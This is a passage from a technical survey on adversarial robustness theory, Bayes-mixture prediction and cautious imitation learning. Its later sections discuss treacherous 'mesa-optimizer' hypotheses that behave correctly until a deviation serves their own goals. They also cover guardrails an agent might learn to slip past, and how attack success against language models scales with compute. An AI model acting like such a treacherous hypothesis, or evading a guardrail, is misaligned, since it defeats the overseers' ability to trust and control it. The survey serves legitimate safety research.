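If the adversary can change every coordinate by up to r, M also grows with log d, which makes d the base of the exponential. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that proper learners cannot avoid this, assuming that no algorithm much faster than exponential can even approximately solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem about satisfying logical conditions. Under this assumption, the exponent cannot grow more slowly than 1/r², at least when the two radii are close enough. For images with brightness scaled from −1 to 1, the usual change of 8/255 of the range gives an exponent of about 250, ignoring constant factors.

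In these bounds, learning time falls as the adversary's strength r grows, because the learner competes with the best robust classifier and fewer classifiers do well when r is larger. The difficulty therefore does not originate with the adversary, unlike in the tasks with a label bit.

The bounds also cover only proper learners. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019), which studies the Euclidean case, leaves open the exact complexity for improper learners.

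More recent work assumes that inputs follow a Gaussian or similar distribution. A linear classifier is then robust on most inputs, because the probability that an input falls within r of the boundary is at most about 0.8r. When labels can be wrong in arbitrary ways, the best ordinary learner fits a polynomial, whose boundary can pass close to many inputs even when the polynomial is accurate. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives a learner that also keeps the share of inputs within r of the boundary proportional to r. Its running time has the same form as the best ordinary learner's, d^(c/e²) up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, and matches a lower bound for statistical query learners. The running time required for proper learners is still unknown.

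Robustness therefore adds little to the computation known methods need in the Gaussian case, but they already needed a lot. With e = 0.1, the exponent is around 100 before constants. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) studies a simpler case, in which the boundary passes through the origin and nobody alters the test inputs. Even in that case, adversarial label noise alone creates strong computational barriers.

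## What neural networks add: size and gradient descent

The barriers in the last section apply to every efficient algorithm, or to every algorithm in some broad class. People mostly train neural networks by gradient descent, which adds two obstacles. The network may be too small to represent a robust classifier, and gradient descent may converge to a fragile network even when a robust one of the same size exists.

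### Smooth fitting takes about m·d parameters

A model can usually fit m examples once it has about m adjustable parameters. Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that fitting noisy examples smoothly takes about d times as many parameters, where d is the input dimension. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. If a function outputs 1 at some input, its output stays positive for every change to that input shorter than 1/L, so a small L guarantees robustness around that input.

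The theorem covers functions with p parameters that output a number, and labels between −1 and 1. It makes three assumptions:

- The labels are noisy. Even given the input, the label has an average variance σ² above zero.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on nearly all inputs. Points spread evenly over a unit sphere have this property, and so do mixtures of a moderate number of such distributions.
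- A small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly, and no parameter is more than polynomially large in m and d.

Then, with high probability, every function in the class with a mean squared training error of at most σ² − ε satisfies (leaving out constants and logarithms)

L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(m·d/p)

If a dataset has the dimensions of CIFAR-10 (m = 50,000 and d = 3,072), but its inputs are drawn from a unit sphere and its labels are coin tosses, a perfect fit has ε/σ = 1.

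| Parameters | L is at least about | 1/L is at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 0.018 |
| 1 million | 12 | 0.08 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.26 |
| 154 million | 1 | 1 |

The table shows how the bound scales, but the proven bound is much weaker than the listed values. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, works out explicit constants, which divide these values of L by 512 and then by the square root of a logarithm. The resulting bounds are too small to be informative.

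The proof resembles the finite-list argument for sample complexity. By isoperimetry, the values of a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L cluster around their average, so the function must have probability below about exp(−d/L²) of being near 1 or of being near −1. If the labels are randomly 1 or −1, roughly half of the m examples require that unlikely value, so the function fits all of them with probability at most about exp(−m·d/L²). If we ignore logarithms, a class with p bounded parameters behaves like a list of about exp(p) functions, so p must be at least about m·d/L² for any of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting.

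A simple construction shows that m·d parameters are also enough. It stores every training input and its label, which takes d + 1 numbers per example. The function is a sum of smooth bumps, one centered at each training input, with a height equal to that input's label. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so the bumps can be wide and the function can change slowly. With fewer parameters, one can first project the inputs onto p/m dimensions, which gives a Lipschitz constant of about √(m·d/p), as in the theorem.

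### How far the law extends

In general, the law needs a limit on the size of the parameters, because a single enormous number can encode many smooth functions. Bubeck and Sellke use this to build a three-layer network that violates the law, though with a very contrived activation function. The limit is unnecessary for two-layer networks with ordinary activations. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves that L must be at least about √(m/width), up to a logarithmic factor, for every piecewise-linear activation. Each neuron puts a kink in the function along a hyperplane. Kinks on different hyperplanes can't cancel each other, so a smooth function can have only small kinks, whatever weights produced them.

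The assumption about the inputs affects the result more. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) extend the law to arbitrary bounded data. According to Peter, their bound that depends on p is of order √(m/p), so the factor of d disappears. They also prove a bound of order m^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters, but m^(1/d) is only 1.004 for m = 50,000 and d = 3,072. Peter obtains the original rate for several kinds of data that Bubeck and Sellke didn't cover, including inputs that form a Markov chain.

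The law also doesn't apply to a model that never fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the law, and that such early stopping had helped in earlier experiments. Training a large network and then compressing it into a small one doesn't avoid the law, which still applies to the small network, up to a factor logarithmic in the size of the large one.

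### Where smoothness and robustness come apart

A robust classifier doesn't have to be smooth everywhere. In the example of two stretches of a line, it can jump from −1 to 1 anywhere in the wide gap between them, which makes its Lipschitz constant infinite but leaves its robust error at zero. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg and colleagues (2026) therefore replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Peter states their result for a finite list of classifiers, where p, the logarithm of the list's size, is at least m: any classifier in the list that fits all m examples has an average distance of at most about p/(m√d).

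Conversely, a function can be smooth and fit all its training data but predict no better than chance on fresh inputs. The sum of bumps is an example. Its robust training error is zero, but a fresh random point on the sphere is far from every training input, so with narrow enough bumps the function outputs zero there. The size law concerns training error and smoothness, not robust error, which is measured on fresh examples. Bubeck and Sellke call the relationship between these quantities a "fantastic open problem".

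They nevertheless compare the law with experiments on the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, in a discussion they label "highly speculative". Robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. If the digits effectively have 15 to 150 dimensions rather than 784, the law predicts one to ten million parameters. For ImageNet, they predicted 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. These predictions depend heavily on the effective dimension, which nobody knows how to measure for this purpose.

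*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) tries to connect the law to robust error on fresh data. Suppose the noise variance is σ² = 0.25, the ordinary training loss is 0.09, and the allowed perturbations can change the output by at most 0.1. The robust training loss is then at most (√0.09 + 0.1)² = 0.16. No function can have a test loss below the noise variance, so the robust test loss is at least 0.25. A smooth function that fits the noise therefore has a gap between its robust training and test losses.

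More and colleagues then show that such a gap requires a rich class of functions, which again forces L to be at least of order m^(1/d). When they consider only functions with small robust loss, the bound also depends on the perturbation radius. But the number of parameters doesn't appear directly in either bound, so the link between size and robust generalization is still incomplete. Their results cover only squared loss, and they leave experiments to future work. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that a vote among many robust minimizers may add capacity much as a larger network does, but they say no formal equivalence follows.

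### Networks that fit the training set but are too small for the task

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) study robust test error directly. They assume that inputs from different classes are at least a fixed distance apart, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. Their networks use the ReLU activation, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.

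A neural network with about m·d parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can have zero robust error on m training examples. But some tasks require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d to get low robust error on new inputs.

The reason is easiest to see without an adversary. A cube in d dimensions contains exponentially many points that are far from one another, and a task can label them in any pattern. An architecture that can fit every pattern must therefore have a VC dimension exponential in d. Since a network's VC dimension is at most polynomial in its number of parameters, the architecture needs exponentially many parameters.

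Li and colleagues prove that exponential network size can be necessary even when a single hyperplane separates the two classes and the perturbations are arbitrarily small. Such a task is easy without perturbations, but the hyperplane may pass very close to many inputs even though the two classes are far apart. A robust boundary then has to bend around those inputs.

If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface inside the larger space, the necessary size is exponential in k instead. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of k slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If the base were 2, the exponential would be about a thousand at k = 10 and about a trillion at k = 40, but the theorem doesn't establish that the base is 2.

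Li and colleagues conjecture that limited network size, rather than poor algorithms, explains the low robust test accuracy of real networks. Their theorem is weak evidence for this, because it describes worst-case tasks. In the task with two Gaussian clouds, for instance, a linear rule with d weights is robust. When the theorem applies, no network of moderate size is robust, so the optimal sample bounds help little, because they only guarantee a result close to the best classifier in the class.

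### Why gradient descent averages features

A network can also be large enough to be robust and still end up fragile. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on two kinds of simplified neural network model. Models of one kind, with a fixed random first layer, remained non-robust at every size, while some models of the other kind became robust at about m·d parameters.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) prove that the training method can itself make a network non-robust. Both study two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

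Suppose the data form 100 tight clusters, 50 for each class, in d = 10,000 dimensions. The cluster centres are perpendicular to one another and have length √d = 100. Any two centres are about 141 apart, so a classifier that finds the nearest centre withstands every change to the input shorter than about 70.

A two-layer network can match this with one neuron per cluster. Each neuron measures how far the input extends in the direction of its cluster's centre and outputs zero unless this is more than half the centre's distance from the origin. At a cluster centre, only one neuron is active. To change the answer, an adversary has to switch that neuron off and switch on a neuron of the other class, which takes a change of about 70 to the input.

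Another network also labels every cluster correctly but has only two active neurons, one for each class. Each neuron's weights are the sum of its class's 50 centres. An adversary can take a step of length 1 away from each of the 50 centres of the correct class and towards each of the 50 centres of the other class. Because these 100 steps are perpendicular, their combined length is only √100 = 10. This change makes the two neurons' outputs equal, and a slightly larger one reverses the answer. The same change works for every cluster in the class.

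With k clusters, the fragile network fails under changes of size about √(d/k), while the robust one withstands changes proportional to √d, so the gap grows with the number of clusters.

Gradient descent favours the fragile network for two related reasons. Early in training, each example pushes the weights of every neuron it activates towards or away from itself, so a neuron that counts towards the first class and responds to many of that class's clusters moves towards their sum. The ordinary loss also does not reward the neuron for specializing in one cluster.

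Later, once the network classifies all its training data correctly, gradient flow on the usual losses moves it towards solutions that separate the classes with small weights. Suppose both networks must output at least 1 on the centres of one class and at most −1 on those of the other. With the best scaling of each neuron, the squared weights and thresholds add up to about 0.28 for the averaging network and about 200 for the robust one. The robust network's total is much larger because it needs 100 neurons, each with a large threshold so that it outputs zero on other clusters.

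Comparing two networks doesn't prove where training ends, because gradient flow may not reach the smallest weights overall. Vardi and colleagues address this by proving that every network that meets the necessary conditions for the small-weight solution is fragile. They assume that the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so each example is effectively its own cluster. If both classes have a substantial share of the examples, changing an input by order √(d/m) is enough to make the network misclassify it. Frei and colleagues prove the result for clusters. Their trained networks classify fresh inputs accurately, however large the network is, but changes of order √(d/k) still cause misclassification.

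These theorems concern ordinary training, not adversarial training. The task is also not computationally hard, unlike the tasks in the cryptographic constructions. In the example, a simple program could group the training inputs by distance and then classify new inputs by the nearest group.

### What finer labels change

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, analyse how networks train on data in clusters with perpendicular centres. They prove that gradient descent leads each neuron to a weighted average of the cluster centres, and they report signs of the same behaviour on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

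They also show that more detailed labels can remove the problem. Suppose the training data in the example label each input with its cluster, one of 100, instead of its class. A neuron that averages 50 centres no longer helps, because it raises the scores of 49 wrong clusters along with the right one. The network learns the centres separately, and the class of the highest-scoring cluster gives the prediction for the original two-class problem. An adversary now has to move an input halfway to another centre to change the prediction, so the size of the change needed rises from 10 to about 70.

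The activation function also affects robustness. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, prove that on similar clustered data, gradient flow finds robust networks with a polynomial version of ReLU instead of the usual one. The tendency towards fragile networks therefore comes from a combination of data, labels and network design. Nobody has proved a comparable result for the deep networks used in practice, where the relevant features are unknown.

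### Measurements on large networks

On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' smaller network beat a larger one. This is consistent with the size law, which gives the minimum size a network needs to fit noise smoothly but doesn't imply that a larger network will be robust.

For language models, the perturbation set is harder to define because changing even one word can alter a text's meaning. Researchers usually measure how often an automated attack succeeds within a given computing budget. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) does this for two families of open models whose sizes span three orders of magnitude, up to more than ten billion parameters. Many of its tests used models fine-tuned to classify text, for instance to detect spam, and attacks that added text to the input.

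Larger models were not consistently more robust without adversarial training. When trained adversarially, they needed fewer adversarial examples than smaller models to reach a given robustness, but more total compute, because each example took more to process. Their robustness also often transferred better to kinds of attack not used in training.

Attackers' success rate also rose smoothly with the compute they used, even against adversarially trained models. When the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much to succeed equally often. If the attacker needed 1.5 times as much each time, for example, ten doublings would multiply the defender's compute by about 1,000 and the attacker's by only about 58. Adversarial training became more effective as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage,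 though this extrapolates beyond the model sizes they tested.

Using more compute when a model answers can also help. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba et al., 2025) tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without any adversarial training for the tasks. In many of the tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, but there were important exceptions. The size law doesn't cover this effect, because the number of parameters stays the same.

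## What a Bayes mixture guarantees on every sequence

The learners in the earlier sections train a classifier that stays fixed when an adversary attacks it. A Bayes mixture keeps learning throughout a sequence, predicting each item from the items before it and then updating on the true item. Its guarantee bounds its total loss on every sequence, including one chosen by an adversary.

### Logarithmic loss and dominance

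Logarithmic loss scores a prediction by the probability p that it gave to what actually happened:

loss = log₂(1/p)

A prediction that gives probability p to the outcome that occurs loses log₂(1/p) bits, which is zero if p = 1, one if p = 1/2 and ten if p = 1/1024. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, explain that storing an outcome of probability p also takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so a good predictor is also a good compressor. The predicted probabilities multiply along a sequence, so their logarithms add, and a predictor's total loss on a sequence x is log₂(1/P(x)), where P(x) is the probability it gives to the whole sequence.

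The mixture M starts from a finite or countably infinite list of hypotheses, each of which is itself a predictor. Every hypothesis has a positive prior weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. M gives a sequence the weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses give it:

M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

M predicts the next item by taking an average of the hypotheses' predictions, using their posterior weights. A hypothesis's posterior weight is its prior weight times the probability it gave to the items so far, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

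The guarantee takes two lines. No term in the sum is negative, so M(x) is at least as large as any single term. For every sequence x and every hypothesis P with prior weight w,

M(x) ≥ w · P(x)

log₂(1/M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + log₂(1/w)

The regret of M, its total loss minus that of the hypothesis, is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits for a sequence of any length. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, M loses at most 20 bits more than the best of them. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* calls the first line "dominance" and describes it as the mixture's most important property.

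### When an adversary chooses the inputs

An imitator has to predict a demonstrator's responses to inputs. Each hypothesis now gives probabilities for the next response, based on the current input and all earlier inputs and responses. It does not predict the inputs. P(x) becomes the product of the probabilities the hypothesis gave to the actual responses, and M is the same weighted sum as before.

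Both lines of the proof still hold, because they don't depend on how the inputs arose. The adversary may know every hypothesis and weight and choose each input after studying all of M's predictions so far. The responses come from the demonstrator, so the bound is useful whenever some hypothesis predicts the demonstrator well.

In the earlier two-bit example, a learner that had seen only the inputs 00 and 11 couldn't tell whether the true rule returned the first bit or the second. A mixture M that gives each rule a weight of 1/2 predicts the responses to 00 and 11 with certainty. If the adversary then presents 01, M gives each answer a probability of 1/2 and loses one bit, which equals the bound. The demonstrator's response eliminates one rule, so M has no further loss.

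### At most 100 bad predictions

Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic and one hypothesis, with prior weight 2^(−100), always predicts its responses with certainty. That hypothesis has no loss, so M's total loss is at most 100 bits. M loses at least one bit whenever it gives the true response a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 100 times.

The posterior weights show why. Each such response at least doubles the weight of the correct hypothesis, which starts at 2^(−100) and can't exceed 1. The same budget of 100 bits limits milder and more serious errors:

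| Probability that M gives the true response | Most times this can happen |
|---|---|
| 1/1024 or less | 10 |
| 10% or less | 30 |
| 50% or less | 100 |
| 90% or less | 657 |
| 99% or less | 6,896 |

These are alternatives, since all errors draw on the same 100 bits.

If the demonstrator acts partly at random, even a perfect hypothesis has some loss, so the goal is for M to match the demonstrator's probabilities. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that M's probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. The squared differences between them, summed over every step and every possible response, have an expected total of at most the natural logarithm of 1/w, or about 69 in this example. For yes-or-no responses, this means that on average there are at most about 3,500 steps where M is off by ten percentage points or more.

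If no hypothesis matches the demonstrator, M still does almost as well as the best hypothesis on the list. But that hypothesis may keep incurring loss, and an adversary can look for the inputs where it is wrong and present them repeatedly.

### Total loss and robust error

Robust error depends on a perturbation set and a distribution over examples. The mixture's bound requires neither because it holds for any inputs in any order. But it limits only the total loss, not which inputs the errors occur on. M might predict a billion responses correctly and then fail on the next input, which an adversary may have chosen because an error there does the most harm.

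The mixture also gets feedback that a test of robust error doesn't provide. In the two-bit example, a test without feedback could present 01 every time, and M would always be undecided, but in a sequence M incurs loss from this weakness only once.

If the demonstrator also responds to altered inputs, the total bound does limit robust error. Suppose that in each round an adversary receives a fresh random input and, whenever possible, replaces it with an allowed alteration for which M gives the true response a probability of 1/2 or less. If such a prediction counts as an error, the adversary's chance of success is M's current robust error, measured against the true function. With w = 2^(−100), the adversary can succeed at most 100 times, so over 10,000 rounds the expected robust error averages at most 1%. This is consistent with the theorem of Gourdeau and colleagues that one flipped bit can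 defeat every learner, because in their setting the learner sees true labels only for unaltered inputs.

### Solomonoff's mixture over all programs

The guarantee helps only if the list contains a good hypothesis with a reasonable weight. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a list of every hypothesis a computer program can express, with weight 2^(−n) for a program of n bits. If a 100-bit program reproduces the demonstrator, the example above applies. If the shortest such program is a megabyte long, M can give the true response a probability of 1/2 or less up to about eight million times. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), this mixture's probabilities converge to the correct ones for data from any computable distribution.

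No program can compute the mixture exactly. That would require deciding, for each program on the list, whether it will ever produce the next item, which no algorithm can do in general. We can only approximate the mixture, for instance by running the first n programs for n steps each, adding up the weights of those that have produced the sequence so far, and then increasing n.

Programs that stall also leave some probability unassigned. If M assigns probability 0.6 to the next bit being 1 and 0.3 to it being 0, the missing 0.1 belongs to programs that never output another bit. Solomonoff's normalization rescales the two probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3, keeping their ratio. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) classifies the normalized mixture as limit computable, meaning that some algorithm produces estimates that converge to the right value.

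But there is no general way to tell how close the current estimate is. A short program that has run for a year without output may still produce the sequence and outweigh all the others. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) describes limit computability as the highest level that an ordinary computer can approximate in the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems. AIXI, a decision-making agent built on Solomonoff's mixture, is beyond that level by default.

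Limiting the programs' running time makes a mixture computable, but not necessarily fast to compute. An efficient predictor may or may not be able to match the bound.

### An imitator that asks for help

Total loss is a poor measure for an imitator that acts, because a single wrong action can do lasting damage. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, address this by letting the imitator hand a decision back to the demonstrator. The environment can be anything and never resets, so the imitator can't practise on repeated copies of it. They mainly assume that the imitator's list of hypotheses includes the demonstrator's policy (its rule for choosing actions) with some prior weight w.

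At each step, the imitator ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight, which it updates only on actions the demonstrator chose. The top set contains every hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all hypotheses ranked at or above it, where α is a small number set in advance. The imitator takes each action with probability equal to the lowest that any hypothesis in the top set assigns it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

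Suppose the top set contains two hypotheses:

| | Left | Right | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 70% | 30% | – |
| Second hypothesis | 60% | 40% | – |
| Imitator | 60% | 30% | 10% |

If the first were certain of "left" and the second of "right", both minimums would be zero and the imitator would always ask.

As long as the true demonstrator is in the top set, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues prove that the demonstrator stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. A related result in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is plausible. If a hypothesis generated the data, the inverse of its posterior weight doesn't rise on average. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying his money by 100, and for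 the same reason the true hypothesis's posterior weight has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its prior weight.

### What the imitation theorem bounds

The imitator must also ask less and less often, or the result would be trivial. If A is the number of possible actions and q is the probability of asking at a given step, then over the imitator's whole lifetime

expected sum of q³ ≤ A · (24/w + 12)/α³

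The proof first bounds the squared disagreement among the top hypotheses on the actions the imitator observes. The imitator observes the demonstrator only when it asks, which adds another factor of q and gives the cube.

Because the sum of cubes is finite, the asking probability q tends to zero, but the total number of requests may still be infinite. If q were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stop asking. When the demonstrator stays in the top set, nearly the same bound applies to the differences between the imitator's and the demonstrator's action probabilities, so the imitator converges to the demonstrator.

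The last theorem, on rare disasters, assumes that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. The imitator takes any given action by itself at most as often as the demonstrator would, and with probability q it lets the demonstrator choose. Each step therefore raises the probability of a given course of events by a factor of at most 1 + q, compared with the demonstrator acting alone. If q is 10% for ten steps, the combined factor is at most 2.6.

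An event that is impossible under the demonstrator is thus also impossible under the imitator while the demonstrator remains in the top set. The guarantee is much weaker for unlikely events, because the imitator might ask unusually often in those cases. When the demonstrator's probability is already very small, squaring it (from 10^(−k) to 10^(−2k)) reduces the bound for the imitator only to about an eighth of its previous value.

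With w = 2^(−100), two actions and α = w/100, the demonstrator stays in the top set with probability 99%, but the theorem's bound on the sum of cubes exceeds 10^128. The mixture's own bound for the same weight is 100 bits.

To see where the difference comes from, suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted deterministic hypotheses. One is correct, and each of the others is wrong at a different one of the first 999 steps. The full mixture loses about 10 bits in total and gives the true response a probability of 1/2 or less only once, when two hypotheses remain. A predictor that follows only the most likely hypothesis could be wrong 999 times if ties go against it. The cautious imitator, with α below 1/1000, asks for help at all 999 steps, because one hypothesis disagrees at each of them.

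Cohen and colleagues call their bound's dependence on w a weakness but consider cases like this extreme. If each response instead ruled out half of the remaining weight, about 100 initial requests would raise a weight of 2^(−100) nearly to 1.

Their simulation also performed far better than the bound. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients, and the imitator has 531,441 hypotheses about their tastes. A client leaves once the recommendations fit some other set of tastes more than 100 times better than the client's own. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average and no client left. With equal prior weights, the theorem's bound for this case is above 10^50. However, the hypotheses included the true demonstrator, whose behaviour consisted of only 12 fixed probabilities.

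### Hypotheses that wait for the right moment

In a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen presented the theorem as a limit on what "mesa-optimizers" could achieve. These are hypotheses that pursue their own goals. Such a hypothesis could predict the demonstrator perfectly until an error would serve its goal, and a bound on total loss does not rule out this kind of failure. Cohen added that eliminating mesa-optimizers in practice might not be easy.

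In the comments on Cohen's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether the number of requests would be practical. A treacherous hypothesis could have far more prior weight than the correct one, and the number of requests might then grow in proportion to the ratio of their weights. He argued that if models take a trillion bits to describe, it would be unsurprising for the correct one to need 100 bits more than a treacherous one, which would make the ratio 2^100. He also expected competent treacherous hypotheses to err very rarely, so early disagreements would not eliminate them.

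Cohen guessed that the correct hypothesis would be the shorter one, since a treacherous hypothesis has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to deviate. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts. For example, a short program might generate a long one and then run it.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a different rule for deterministic demonstrators with two possible responses. If the treacherous hypotheses have a combined weight of at most ε, the imitator acts only when the hypotheses that favour one response outweigh the others by more than ε, so the treacherous ones can't have determined its choice. Christiano agreed that this settles the number of requests when the demonstrator is deterministic, but he thought ε could well be 2^100 or more times the weight of the correct hypothesis.

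In a later paper, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six published arguments that advanced imitators of humans could cause human extinction. Most of these arguments involve a dangerous subroutine inside the imitator. In another, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic about using a Bayesian imitator to restrain a reward-seeking agent. They argue from algorithmic information theory that penalizing the agent for departing from the imitator's predictions can fail, and they propose a more cautious rule, "Don't do anything I mightn't do."

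### Whether approximations inherit the guarantee

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda make their imitator computable by restricting the list to programs that run in linear time, which they call only "marginally more practical". They admit that a real demonstrator will never exactly match a computational model. They find it plausible that a close match would keep bad events unlikely, but they don't prove it. They also say they can't offer general advice on choosing α, which depends on the unknown weight w.

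Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a neural approximation to the Bayes mixture in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would estimate the probabilities of answers to questions without pursuing goals. Like the mixture, it would weight theories by brevity and fit to the data, then average their predictions. They consider this safer than committing to a single theory, which may assign high probability to a wrong answer about whether an action is harmful.

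Since the exact average is infeasible to compute, one neural network would generate theories and another would learn to answer questions, largely from synthetic data that the theories produce. The training objective has a unique optimum at the correct probabilities, apart from questions where these are undefined. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect the answers to converge to the correct ones as computing power grows. They acknowledge that real training will stop short of the optimum, and they discuss three kinds of error:

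- **Missed theories.** The first network may never find a good theory, and only trying every theory could rule this out. They suggest including all existing scientific theories from the start.
- **Inaccurate details.** The network may find roughly the right theory but get parts of it wrong. Confidence intervals could then support stricter safety thresholds.
- **Adversarial inputs.** Someone may search for a question that the second network answers badly. They suggest longer reasoning at run time and refusing suspicious questions.

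Convergence in the limit is a weaker property than dominance. Suppose a network gives every true response 99% of the probability that the exact mixture gives it. The extra loss is 0.0145 bits per response, but over a million responses it adds up to about 14,500 bits, far more than the mixture's 100 bits. The mixture's finite bound carries over to the network only if the network's errors shrink fast enough that the extra losses have a finite sum on every sequence, including those an adversary chooses. Low average error on synthetic data doesn't ensure this. If the network misses the correct theory completely, that theory's weight is effectively zero and the bound on regret against it is infinite.

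Christiano raised a related doubt about ordinary training. He compared searching for a neural network to searching for the single most likely hypothesis, and thought efficient algorithms would probably run one hypothesis most of the time. As the example with 1,000 hypotheses shows, a predictor that does this can make a number of errors proportional to 1/w, while the mixture's loss grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

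The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues studies a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the action is too dangerous under any sufficiently plausible hypothesis. The paper's simulation had only 1,024 candidate hypotheses, so the guardrail could use exact posterior weights. It blocked almost every action when many hypotheses counted as plausible. A practical guardrail would need a learned estimate of the risk, and the paper lists approximation error among its open problems. The agent might learn to find actions whose danger is underestimated.

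## Whether an efficient predictor can match the mixture

A computer can evaluate a Bayes mixture over a few thousand fast hypotheses by running them all. But Solomonoff's mixture covers every program, and even a mixture over the keys of one cipher has too many hypotheses to run one by one. An efficient predictor might still reach nearly the same total loss without running every hypothesis. For a mixture over all fast programs, whether such a predictor exists depends largely on whether one-way functions exist.

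### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

For any computable predictor P, there is a computable sequence that P predicts no better than chance. Each bit of the sequence is the one to which P gives the lower probability given the earlier bits, or 0 if there is a tie. P never gives the true next bit a probability above 1/2, so its total log loss on the first T bits is at least T bits.

Laplace's rule is a simple example. It predicts a 1 with probability (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of bits so far + 2). At the first step, 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the sequence starts with 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the next bit is 1, which makes the two equally likely again. The result is 010101…, which a tiny program predicts perfectly. Laplace's rule loses about 1,005 bits on the first 1,000 bits of this sequence.

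The program for the sequence is only slightly longer than P's program, because it runs P and picks the less likely bit. If the sequence's program is n bits long, Solomonoff's mixture loses at most n bits on the sequence, so P's loss exceeds the mixture's by at least T − n. Philip Dawid used this kind of argument in 1985. Shane Legg showed in 2006 that it also implies that a predictor that succeeds on every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. Some sequence also defeats Solomonoff's mixture, but no program can generate it, because the mixture's loss is finite on every sequence that a program can generate.

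The argument also works with time limits. If P takes t steps per prediction, the program that generates the sequence takes slightly more than t steps per bit. So no predictor can match a mixture over all programs that run a little longer than it does. But the argument doesn't rule out a predictor that takes t³ steps and matches the mixture over all programs that take t steps, and such a predictor would still count as efficient. The sequence is also only guaranteed to be hard for the predictor it was built for, and another may predict it as easily as 010101….

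### A seed that no efficient predictor can find

Cryptography gives a stronger obstacle, a single fast source that no efficient predictor can predict well. Suppose a pseudorandom generator turns a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. A mixture that gives all 2¹²⁸ seeds equal weight loses at most 128 bits. Each output bit rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so after about 140 bits usually only the true seed fits, and the mixture predicts the rest with certainty.

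An efficient predictor has a loss of almost a million bits on the generator's output. The probabilities that a predictor gives to all possible million-bit strings add up to 1, so fewer than one string in 2⁴⁰ can have a loss below 999,960 bits. On truly random bits, the predictor therefore has a loss that low less than once in a trillion tries. If this happened noticeably more often on the generator's output, anyone could tell the output from random bits by measuring the predictor's loss, which would contradict the definition of a pseudorandom generator.

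The predictor has all the information it needs after about 140 bits, but to use that information, it would have to find the seed. A computer that tested a billion billion seeds per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

The gap between efficient predictors and the mixture is not a consequence of adversarial perturbations, since this example has no inputs to perturb and its source doesn't react to the predictor. The encoded classification tasks rely on the same difficulty, and the adversary in those tasks only had to erase a label that let the learner avoid it.

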